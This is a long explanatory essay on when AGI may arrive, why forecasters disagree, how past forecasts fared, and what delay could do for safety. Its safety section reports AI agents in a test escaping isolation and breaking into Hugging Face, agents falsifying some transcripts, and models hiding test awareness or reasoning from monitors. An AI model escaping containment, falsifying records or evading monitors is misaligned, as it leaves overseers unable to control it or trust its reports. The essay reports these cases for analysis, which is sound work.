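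Erdil expects growth to slow before then, because booming industries usually slow down. The revenue of internet companies doubled about every year in the 1990s, but after inflation it has doubled at most twice since 2000. In Erdil's preferred forecast for AI, the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling. If the first doubling took a year, seven doublings would take 26 years instead of seven. If the growth rate halved with each doubling, as it does when revenue rises by a fixed amount each year, they would take 127 years.

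The forecast is therefore very sensitive to how quickly growth fades, and the 30% is a judgement. Erdil wrote in 2025 that it would be surprising if the industry's revenue doubled every year for eight years. Lifland and colleagues estimate that the leading developer's revenue has so far grown much faster, by five to seven times a year, although a single company can grow faster than its industry.

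A second calculation, by Erdil, compares the computing power of chips with that of human brains. He assumes that a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the world's eight billion brains perform about 8 × 10²⁴. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips together performed about 4 × 10²¹, or roughly one two-thousandth as many. If chips keep getting cheaper at the present rate and the world spends $10 trillion a year on them, the chip total will reach about 10²⁶ in the mid-2040s. If it grows at a constant annual rate until then, it will pass the total for brains in about 2040.

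This matters if AI needs about as much computation as a person to do the same work. Erdil's evidence is that AI in 2025 earned about $10,000 a year per top-end chip, close to the world's average output per person, and that this figure had not risen since ChatGPT appeared, although models had become far more capable. An objection is that counting operations ignores the value of speed and quality. A thousand people thinking at normal speed can't replace one exceptional scientist thinking fifty times as fast, and research may depend more on such scientists than on numbers. Erdil's calculation is better for estimating when AI could replace the whole workforce than when it could transform research.

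Erdil also expects economic growth to accelerate eventually, once AI has automated enough of the economy to build chips, power stations and robots much faster. He and Kokotajlo disagree about whether this acceleration can begin inside a data centre or has to wait until AI has automated enough of the wider economy.

Even Erdil's dates have been getting earlier. Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who had run Epoch AI together, discussed AGI as another three decades away in a 2025 conversation with Patel. By late 2026, Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 14 years away.

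### How general technologies spread

Most work also depends on people and organisations that change slowly. This is the central point of Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI with electricity and the internet. They call AI "normal" even though they think it could matter as much as the industrial revolution. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products, and spreading those products through society. They argue that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, adoption trails decades behind what the technology can do.

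This happened with electricity. Factory owners at first replaced a large steam engine with a large electric motor, kept the same shafts and belts, and gained little. The big gains came after they rebuilt their factories around many small motors, which took decades because they needed new buildings, new machines and workers with different skills.

AI seems to be following a similar course in software. A study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. If the 180% figure held throughout and everything else took as long as before, a 30% rise in releases would mean that coding had been only about 36% of the work of producing software, with the rest being testing, reviewing and deciding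 what to build.

The wider economy shows little sign of departing from past trends. US output per hour was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the previous two years. The journalist Derek Thompson quotes the AI researcher François Chollet as saying there is "still zero job from 2022" that AI can perform from start to finish. Thompson adds that employment and wages have risen for radiologists, whom people once expected AI to replace.

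These facts are good evidence about how quickly AI is adopted, but weaker evidence about what it can do. Software firms may need years to reorganise around an AI that could already do most of their work. Under the definitions based on what machines could do, an AI that outperformed every surgeon would count even if no hospital allowed it to operate. AGI could therefore arrive in 2028 even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about how slowly AI will spread.

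Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan seem to accept something close to this. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they wrote that they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but that the pace of social transformation will depend on how fast people and organisations change. They also see a growing gap between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. They accept that AI may speed up drug discovery, but point out that clinical trials would still take years, and they want people to look for ways to make trials faster.

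Narayanan's position on AI that improves itself has become more open. A 2025 O'Reilly article quotes him as expecting even recursive self-improvement to follow the usual patterns. In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), he says the framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, and gives self-improvement as the example. He still does not think that any single laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

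Slow adoption can delay AGI itself. AI developers learn much of what jobs involve by watching AI attempt them, so if hospitals and builders keep AI out, developers will lack the data to train it for that work. Slow adoption would also leave them less revenue to pay for the next generation of chips. Both effects are larger for milestones that include surgery and plumbing than for milestones such as writing software.

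### What it takes to reach 2070 or 2100

Few people who publish detailed forecasts now have a median AGI date as late as 2070. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* tracks how named forecasters' medians changed between 2023 and April 2026. Besiroglu and Erdil have the latest medians on its chart, which ends in the mid-2040s. The tracker may underrepresent people with long timelines, because it covers only those who have published at least two precise forecasts, and someone who doesn't expect AGI before 2100 has little reason to keep publishing updates.

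In 2023, a group of AI researchers put the date for full automation of labour at 2116. In 2025, Erdil cited the economist William Nordhaus as believing that AI might need more than 100 years to surpass people.

Many more people think late dates are reasonably likely, though not the most likely outcome. The median LEAP expert gives a 20% chance that AGI will not arrive before 2100. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord forecasts when AI will be able to take over the world if its goals are wrong and will double the pace of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, but his middle 80% runs from three years to a hundred, so he gives a 10% chance that such AI will not arrive until after about 2126.

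If the chance of AGI arriving were the same every year from the end of 2026, a median of 2070 would imply a chance of about 1.6% a year, and a median of 2100 about 0.9%. Someone who gives AGI a 34% chance of arriving by 2030, as in the table above, can still have a median of 2070, but only if the yearly chance drops to 0.7% after 2030. For a median of 2100, it would have to drop to 0.4%.

To defend such a low figure, a forecaster has to believe that more chips and more training will not be enough to produce AGI. The most natural reason to believe this is that AGI needs several new ideas, each about as important as the neural network design behind today's language models, and that researchers can only find them in sequence. If breakthroughs come at random at a known average rate, the number of ideas still missing determines the median arrival date.

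| Breakthroughs still missing | Median if one comes every 15 years on average | Median if one comes every 5 years on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2037 | 2030 |
| 3 | 2067 | 2040 |
| 5 | 2097 | 2050 |

A median forecast near 2070 could come from assuming that AGI needs three more breakthroughs, perhaps one each for learning on the job, judgement and physical skill, and that they arrive one after another, on average 15 years apart. But researchers are working on all three at once. If the breakthroughs can come in any order, each after an average wait of 15 years, the median is about 2050. Fifteen years may also be too long. The first reasoning models appeared in 2024, seven years after the design behind language models, and far more people and money have gone into AI since 2017. AI now helps with the research too.

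A late date is easier to defend for a broader milestone, such as automating all jobs. Suppose AI masters all desk work in 2045, and robots good enough for every trade take another 25 years because companies have to design, build and test them and bring their cost below human wages. Full automation would then come in 2070, even if AI research isn't missing any key idea. The 25-year delay is the most doubtful assumption, since an economy with unlimited expert-level AI engineers might develop robots much faster than people have. A forecaster who expects full automation only in 2100 would have to think that those engineers could do little to shorten the physical work of building and testing.

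War, economic collapse or an agreed halt to AI development could also delay AGI until late in the century. A forecaster may well give one of these a one-in-five chance, but would arrive at a median arrival date of 2070 only if they also thought that a very long interruption was likely, or that AGI was already some way off without one.

The timelines considered long are shorter than they used to be. Ord recalls Helen Toner's observation that "long" timelines used to mean no sign of AGI for at least 30 years, whereas many people now known for long timelines expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years.

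## Why people read the same evidence differently

Forecasters who agree on a definition of AGI and look at the same data can still give dates decades apart, often because they started from different priors. A prior is the probability someone gives a claim before seeing new evidence.

### Priors and base rates

Suppose Ruth starts from history. Perhaps two changes, the spread of farming and the industrial revolution, have been as large as the one AGI would bring, so she expects such changes to be rare. Omar starts from the past few years of AI, in which most measures have grown exponentially. Both think one of two stories is true. AGI has a 15% chance of arriving each year in the fast story and a 1% chance in the slow one. Ruth gives the fast story a 5% chance of being true, and Omar gives it 50%.

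An AI then does something that both consider four times as likely in the fast story as in the slow one. Bayes' rule gives their new odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio here is 4. Ruth's odds on the fast story rise from 1:19 to 4:19, a 17% chance, and Omar's rise from 1:1 to 4:1, an 80% chance. The table adds a second and third result of the same strength and measures every wait from the end of 2026.

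| Results seen | Ruth: chance of fast story | Ruth: median | Omar: chance of fast story | Omar: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 2090 | 50% | 2039 |
| One | 17% | 2076 | 80% | 2032 |
| Two | 46% | 2042 | 94% | 2031 |
| Three | 77% | 2033 | 98% | 2031 |

Neither makes a mistake, but their medians are still 44 years apart after the first result. The second result is no stronger than the first, but it moves Ruth's median 34 years earlier because by then she gives the fast story a probability of nearly 50%.

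Superforecasters' dates have moved rather like Ruth's. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. According to a comment under *The case for AGI by 2030*, the median superforecaster at that time gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2081. In spring 2026 the LEAP superforecasters said 2047, assuming it comes this century. Differences in how the questions were worded may explain some of the change.

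Ruth's base rate also depends on which upheavals she counts. If she counts only farming and industry, upheavals come thousands of years apart, and even 1% a year is generous. If she also counts electricity, computers and the internet, there have been several in the past 150 years.

People can also disagree about the likelihood ratio. Someone who thinks AI will master every task with a checkable answer long before it can run an office expects impressive proofs whether AGI is near or far off. The ratio is then close to 1, and a proof hardly changes their forecast. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* identifies this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil. A forecaster who agrees with Lifland about how fast benchmark scores will rise can still predict a late date for AGI if they think benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards it.

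### How past forecasts turned out

Two founders of AI research made predictions that were decades too early. Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be mostly solved within a generation. These failed predictions are a good reason to be wary of experts who say AGI is close.

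Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the 18 months of progress up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did so by less. The leaders of AI companies somewhat overestimated it. Todd estimates that what they predicted would happen in six months generally took between six and 18 months.

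| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | AI passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
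| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem of Millennium Prize rank | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd made the FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench forecasts as a member of the LEAP panel. They were higher than most of the panel's, so the typical panellist was even further off.

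The 2054 date was the median in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, which missed by 28 years an event less than two years away. Some smaller groups came closer. The 17 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) had a median of December 2035 and gave more than a 25% chance that it would happen before 2030. A small prediction market, *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, gave a 55% chance for 2025 to 2029. Todd had given only a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly from expecting a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new insight.

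Todd also gives more general reasons why the forecasts underestimated progress. In early 2025 nobody knew whether AI would stay on the faster trend that had begun in 2024 or fall back to the older one. Many of Todd's forecasts were about halfway between the two, but AI stayed on the faster one. Todd had also misjudged what steady growth looks like on a test. If a score doubles at regular intervals, going from 10% to 20% takes no longer than going from 2% to 4%.

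Not every group of forecasters underestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's article compares results with the forecasts of 421 people who answered an AI Digest survey around the start of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of that year was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They expected AI to reach 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, but it reached 81%. They did underestimate the combined yearly revenue rate of three leading AI companies, which was $30.4 billion rather than the $16 billion they expected.

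Older forecasts also have a mixed record. In 2016, AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 specific milestones, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged in 2023 that their predictions had been about right overall. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* found that forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

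The scenario *AI 2027* made an unusually large number of checkable predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that the measurable ones were coming true at about 65% of the predicted pace. Coding scores lagged, but OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. By August, with more data, their group put the pace at 70% to 90%. At 75% of the predicted pace, an event the scenario places 24 months after publication would happen after 32 months.

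The group is scoring its own predictions, and the result depends on how it weights them. In February, averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, while averaging over categories gave between 58% and 66%. Todd still ranks the scenario among the most accurate forecasts of the period, although it was meant to describe an especially fast route to AGI. In the scenario, the largest AI company is earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's rate was about $65 billion.

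### What a short record says about a distant date

These scores are much better evidence about 2028 than about 2060. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to do every task by 2030 predicted 2025 about as well as those who expected this later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance, so their accuracy over one year gave no reason to prefer either group's date.

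Economic evidence so far also does little to favor either short or long timelines. Most forecasters rightly expected AI to have little effect on output and employment by now. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the past three years. Someone who expects AGI in 2045 would have predicted this, and so would Todd, who thought there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030 but wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would carry on as normal for a while. Because both views predict this result, its likelihood ratio is about 1.

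The next few years should be more informative. The executives expect AI to raise their firms' productivity by an average of 1.4% over three years and to cut employment by 0.7%. If AI can do all white-collar work by 2028, those figures will probably prove far too low, at least where firms adopt it quickly. If productivity in 2029 is close to what they expect, either AI will have fallen short of that or firms will have been slow to use it, and forecasters will need other evidence to tell which.

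General skill at forecasting is not a reliable guide either. Superforecasters have the best record on geopolitical questions, but on questions about AI they did worse than the experts. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasting systems now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but that nobody knows how much their skill declines on other kinds, such as what would happen if some condition held. Forecasts about 2070 are even harder to check, because forecasters cannot practise on many such questions and learn from the answers.

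A short record can still refute a particular argument for a late date. For example, AI's proofs refuted the argument that AI could never solve open mathematical problems, though they did much less to weaken arguments about the difficulty of building robots.

### Kokotajlo's changing dates

Daniel Kokotajlo has published forecasts for long enough to show how one person's predicted date for AGI has changed with the evidence. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists his median forecasts up to January 2026. In the later forecasts, AGI means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

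| When | Median | Basis or reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | Inferred from a 30% chance by 2040 |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | Inferred from a 40% chance by 2040 |
| November 2020 | 2030 | Even chance of passing a "point of no return" |
| August 2021 | 2029 | Stated later, looking back |
| December 2022 | 2027 | He had joined OpenAI that year |
| February 2025 | 2028 | Gaps between benchmarks and real work |
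| November 2025 | 2030 | Progress slower than in *AI 2027* |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | Published forecast |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | Faster growth in time horizons, and better coding agents |

In November 2026 he and his colleagues moved their dates earlier again, after METR's report on Anthropic.

In the winter of 2025–26, Daniel Kokotajlo pushed back his AGI forecast, and several newspapers reported this as a retreat from a confident forecast of 2027. They had compared his new median with the year he considered most likely when *AI 2027* was published. His median at publication was 2028, so it moved by between two and three years.

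If forecasters can predict the direction of their next revision, they should already have made it. Between 2018 and 2022, Kokotajlo's median only moved earlier, by about 43 years in total. He may have reacted too weakly to each piece of news, or AI may have kept surprising him. Since 2025 he has revised it in both directions, which is closer to how a forecaster who uses all the available evidence would behave. Lifland's median also changed direction, moving from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, then to 2035 by January 2026.

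A forecast can move later without any bad news, because each year that passes without AGI rules out the earliest dates and pushes the median back. Someone who thinks AGI has the same chance of arriving each month until it does, with a median wait of 30 months, should keep saying "30 months" until it arrives. A sceptic commenting on *The case for AGI by 2030* found it suspicious that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said AGI was two to three years away and was still saying so 20 months later. With a 30-month median, the chance of 20 months passing without AGI is 0.5^(20/30), or 63%, so repeating the forecast once proves little. The chance of five such periods passing without it, and so of repeating the forecast five times, is only 10%.

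### Incentives and selection

The leaders of AI companies benefit when investors expect AGI soon. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five public predictions by September and marked four as missed. Three came from heads of AI companies: Amodei on AI writing 90% of code, Sam Altman on AI agents joining the workforce, and Elon Musk on AI smarter than any human, all by the end of 2025. But the anonymous site deliberately picks the "loudest" predictions, which are more likely to be extreme. Todd's broader comparison suggests that the leaders have a modest bias over short periods.

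Some researchers at AI companies expect automated AI research even sooner than Kokotajlo and Lifland did in April. The AI Futures Project gives their view a little weight. If nobody at those companies thought AI could replace their programmers by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt that it could. Some do think so, which is weak evidence that it could, although many of their colleagues disagree.

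People who work on AI safety are also a selected group, since someone who expects AGI in 2100 has less reason to join them. The AI Digest recruited its forecasters through its newsletter and social media, and their answers clearly reflect this selection. Half expected machines to do every task by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Yet their forecasts were close on most benchmarks and far too low on revenue. They should have been too high across the board if selection had made the group too quick to believe in rapid progress. The forecasters did badly overestimate public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem when about 0.6% did.

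Forecasters also influence one another. In 2021, when his median forecast was 2060, Lifland discounted people with earlier dates as biased or unrepresentative. In mid-2024 he moved his median from 2038 to 2035, at least partly because he was spending time with such people. Correcting for other people's bias can also lead to errors if the correction is larger than the bias.

Public sceptics also risk their reputations if they change their minds. *Timeline of AI timelines* records that Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI forecasts, challenged Musk in 2022 to a $100,000 bet over a prediction of AGI by 2029. In 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted the kind of mathematical progress that came a year later, and Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

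Yet people's interests do not reliably predict the dates they forecast. Erdil co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, but gave one of the most distant published medians. People with a stake in AI can also be right. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with a company that builds AI forecasters, wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reversed that judgement. Anyone can check his new view against the leaderboard of a public tournament, where AI agents held five of the top ten places.

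### Ord's case for broad timelines

In an essay published by Forethought, Toby Ord argues that most people should spread their probability over a wide range of dates rather than adopt an early or late one. When two equally well-informed people disagree, each should expect the other to be right about half the time, but a narrow range gives very little chance that informed people on the other side see things more clearly. Many of those people are also very unsure themselves. Ord looked at a set of leading forecasts from 2023 and found that the 10% and 90% dates were at least 50 years apart in every one.

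Across all questions in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. If an expert gave every colleague's view the same weight as their own, the variance of their forecast would roughly double, and its typical spread would grow by a factor of √2, or about 40%.

Ord thinks some of the apparent disagreement comes from differences in emphasis. One person says AI could transform the world within a few years, and another says it will more likely take ten or twenty. Both statements are true under Ord's own forecast.

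A broad forecast also affects planning. Ord says a minister who picks whichever credible date is most convenient is like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. But long projects can still be worthwhile. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and Ord gives a one-in-five chance that transformative AI will arrive before then. Even if the book would then be worthless, it keeps 80% of its expected value.

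One objection to broad forecasts is that they can hide a refusal to update. Ord's middle 80% of probability runs from three years to a hundred, so hardly anything that happens in the next decade could show his forecast to be wrong. Choosing a midpoint can also be a mistake, as it was when Todd's forecasts fell halfway between two trends.

One remedy is to change how much weight each view gets as results come in. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in 2025 a quarter of LEAP's experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave 30%. After AI solved one in 2026, someone who had trusted the two groups equally should have raised their trust in the more optimistic group from 50% to 0.81/(0.81 + 0.30), or 73%. Their trust should rise less for questions about office work or plumbing, where success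 in mathematics is a weaker guide.

Broad forecasters can also say in advance what would change their minds. Ruth could announce that a certain result would raise her chance of the fast story from 5% to 17%. If that result came and she still said 5%, her critics could reasonably say she was ignoring the evidence.

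## What extra years before AGI could make safer

People who want AGI to come later mostly hope that the world will be better prepared for it. A later arrival is safer if people use the extra years to prepare, if that preparation lowers the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe, and if waiting does not add more danger than the preparation removes.

AI could cause several kinds of catastrophe. In a loss of control, AI pursues goals its developers never intended and people can no longer stop or correct it. Misuse means someone deliberately uses AI to do great harm, for example by making a biological weapon. Concentration of power means a small group uses AI to rule without needing anyone else's consent or labour. Social disruption means the job market, courts, schools or elections stop working because AI changes them faster than people can adapt.

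Losing control of AI is the risk that gets the most attention. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo says this loss of control is more likely than not if companies keep racing, because progress would be too fast and the AIs' work too complex for people to understand. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* therefore describes a world that delays superintelligence until 2040.

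### When waiting pays

The economist Li Gan works out when a pause makes AI safer. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, measures danger as a hazard, the chance per month of a catastrophe that has not yet happened. If the hazards over a period add up to *H*, the chance of catastrophe in that period is 1 − e^(−*H*). One month's pause then lowers the total hazard by about

*mA* − *w*

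where *A* is all the hazard still ahead, *m* is the share of it that a month of safety research removes, and *w* is the hazard of living with existing AI for another month.

Gan applies this to the 18 months that the AI Futures Project expects between an Automated Coder and AI that matches top experts at everything. At full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 75%, so *A* starts at 1.386. With *m* at 0.086 and *w* at 0.002, a one-month pause reduces risk by a net 0.117 on the same scale as *A*. A one-year pause cuts the chance of catastrophe to 40%. If safety research achieved nothing, *m* would be zero and the pause would only add danger.

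Gan took the 75% and 40% figures from the AI Futures Project and chose *m* to fit them. The result shows what those judgements imply, but it is not evidence that safety research is so productive, and nobody has measured its productivity.

*AI Safety* (2024), a philosophy paper, presents a pessimistic argument that precautions that prevent small disasters also give AI more time to become powerful, so the disaster that eventually gets past them is worse. To avoid this, safety has to improve faster than the danger grows. Similarly, delaying AGI by ten years to prepare might not help if computing power accumulated in the meantime and made the eventual transition much more abrupt.

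### What a delay buys

Some safety research has to happen in sequence. A team cannot test a lie detector for AI until it has invented one, and cannot sensibly build a monitoring system around the detector until it has seen the test results. Adding teams lets more inventions be tried at once, but each still has to go through these steps in order. A delay gives them time to do so, if the teams keep working. Spending more on safety research can replace some of that time. In Gan's scenario, a company that raises the share of its computing power used for safety research from 5% to 100% learns about 2.7 times as fast, so a year's progress takes four and a half months.

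Developers also learn from the failures of weaker AI, which do less harm than the same failures would with an AI able to resist shutdown. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped their isolation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had a system for monitoring its models' written reasoning, but it was not running during the test. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that OpenAI later concluded the system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

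Learning of this kind takes time and access to AI capable enough that researchers can learn from its failures. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes a cycle in which researchers audit a model during training, look for the cause of any warning sign, rewind the training and try again. If each cycle took three months, researchers could make four attempts in one year and twenty in five. But if a delay froze AI at its present level, they would probably learn less and less from later attempts.

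Outside testers are often limited more by access than by time. Staff from METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the July break-in. They had about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written, but they could not question the main model involved, and another six months on the same terms would not have changed that.

A law could give testers access, but passing one takes time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives LEAP panellists' estimates of when the US, the UK or the EU will first restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. If AGI arrives in 2028, governments will probably have no experience of restricting a release when they most need to do it.

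Security depends more on money and priorities than on time. A thief who copies a model can strip out its safeguards, but a company could start next month to spend much more on preventing theft. Holden Karnofsky's *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* lists information security among the measures that people worried about existential risk seemed to neglect, and delay alone doesn't fix that. Replacing old software in hospitals and power grids, however, takes years. The median LEAP expert expects Americans to report $46 billion of cybercrime losses in 2031 if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. In the slow case, defenders would have more time and criminals would have weaker tools.

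Extra calendar time matters most for jobs and institutions. Suppose 4% of bookkeepers retire or change careers each year, and AI removes 30% of bookkeeping jobs. Over ten years, about a third of bookkeepers would have left anyway, so employers could cut the jobs by not replacing them. Over two years, only 8% would have left, and more than a fifth of the original workforce would lose their jobs. Money for retraining and benefits would reduce the harm, but workers would still have less time to plan.

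Democratic institutions may also need time. The median LEAP expert gives roughly a 25% chance that, if AI progresses rapidly, at least two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. Without assuming rapid progress, the experts expect little change in how many of the ten are authoritarian.

### Putting a number on earlier preparation

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *The benefit of intervening sooner* offers a quick estimate of what a few years are worth. Suppose a plan would prevent an AI catastrophe once it is complete. Finishing it *n* years sooner lowers the chance of catastrophe by roughly

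*f* × *n*

where *f* is the yearly probability that catastrophe would strike between the earlier and the later finishing date. Only those years count. If AGI arrives before both dates the plan is too late either way, and if it arrives after both the plan is ready either way. Delaying AGI by *n* years has the same effect as finishing *n* years sooner, provided that people work on the plan just as hard during the delay.

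This example uses two invented forecasts, both lognormal curves that start at the end of 2026. In the early one, AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a 90% chance by mid-2030 (*σ* = 1). In the late one, it has a 10% chance of arriving by about 2050, 50% by the end of 2070 and 90% by about 2110 (*σ* = 0.5). The example also assumes that AGI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it arrives before the plan is ready, and no chance if it arrives afterwards.

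Under the early forecast, AGI has a 36% chance of arriving in 2028 or 2029, or 18% a year. That makes *f* about 3.6% (20% of 18%), so having a plan ready at the end of 2027 instead of 2029 removes about 7.3 percentage points of risk.

| Plan ready at the end of | Risk removed, early forecast | Risk removed, late forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 instead of 2029 | 7.3 points | Almost none |
| 2030 instead of 2032 | 0.9 points | Almost none |
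| 2070 instead of 2072 | Almost none | 0.7 points |

People who believe the early forecast should put nearly all their effort into plans that could work within three years. Any particular two years offer little benefit to those who believe the late forecast, because AGI is unlikely to arrive then.

The difference between the forecasts matters far more. If a plan will be ready at the end of 2040, AGI almost certainly arrives first under the early forecast, so the risk is close to the full 20%. Under the late forecast, AGI has a 1% chance of arriving first, so the risk is 0.2%. Delaying AGI further, from 2070 to 2100, would remove almost no risk, because the plan would already have been ready for decades.

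Benson-Tilsen's own example is a much slower plan, in which researchers first find a way to increase human intelligence and the enhanced people then work out how to make AGI safe. The plan has no chance of finishing in its first 20 years, and after that it still needs ten successive stages of research, averaging two years each. Starting such a long plan earlier helps more when AGI is further off. If the yearly chance of ruin is 5%, starting in 10 years instead of 15 lowers the overall chance of ruin by only 1.8 percentage points, because ruin would probably come before the plan finished in either case. If the yearly chance is 3%, the same earlier start lowers the overall chance by 3.1 points.

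The estimate assumes that the plan works if people finish it, and that the pace of work on it doesn't depend on how close AGI is. The second assumption fails if people work harder as AGI approaches, or if advanced AI does some of the work.

### Whether safety research keeps pace

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, is a natural test of how quickly safety research advances. Amodei has argued that if researchers could look inside models, they might systematically block every trick for getting past the safeguards. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to fully explain the mechanisms inside its models. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that over the past year the team had shifted substantially towards work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was a growing need to find out why models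 misbehave and to catch misbehavior as it happens.

Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). These decisions may be a sign that full understanding is many years off. They may also reflect how soon the teams expect powerful AI, since a group that expected AGI in 2070 would have time to spend a decade on full understanding.

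Partial tools have improved faster. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe another's internal activity in writing, and a second to reconstruct the activity from that description alone. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. Anthropic used the method when auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases where the model's internal activity showed that it had recognised a test without saying so.

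Developers can often catch misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works, but this older method is becoming less dependable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor in this way than GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve and deploy tools that inspect a model's internal activity directly. In the Hugging Face case, METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale.

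Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, is more hopeful. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* revisits an early image model whose last layer had seemed incomprehensible. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata believes that most neurons in today's largest models are understandable too. If so, researchers could catch up quickly, although knowing what each neuron responds to is far from enough to predict what billions of them will do together.

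Safety research is advancing, but it has no index like those for AI capability, so there is no good way to tell whether the gap between the two is growing. Expert guesses about the value of more safety effort therefore range widely. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, puts the chance of an AI takeover at 7% with strong international cooperation and about ten years for safety work, and at 75% with almost no dedicated effort. The two cases also differ in money and political will, so time alone can't explain the whole 68-point difference.

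### What the expert panel expects

In May and June 2026, LEAP's panellists estimated the chance that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's estimates.

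| Progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Some of the gap must come from slow worlds that never reach AGI this century. If 70% of slow worlds do reach AGI, and all the risk comes from AGI, the risk in those worlds would be about 3% (2/0.7), still less than a third of the figure for rapid progress. These answers suggest that the experts expect a later AGI to be safer. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed on one reason, that fast progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt.

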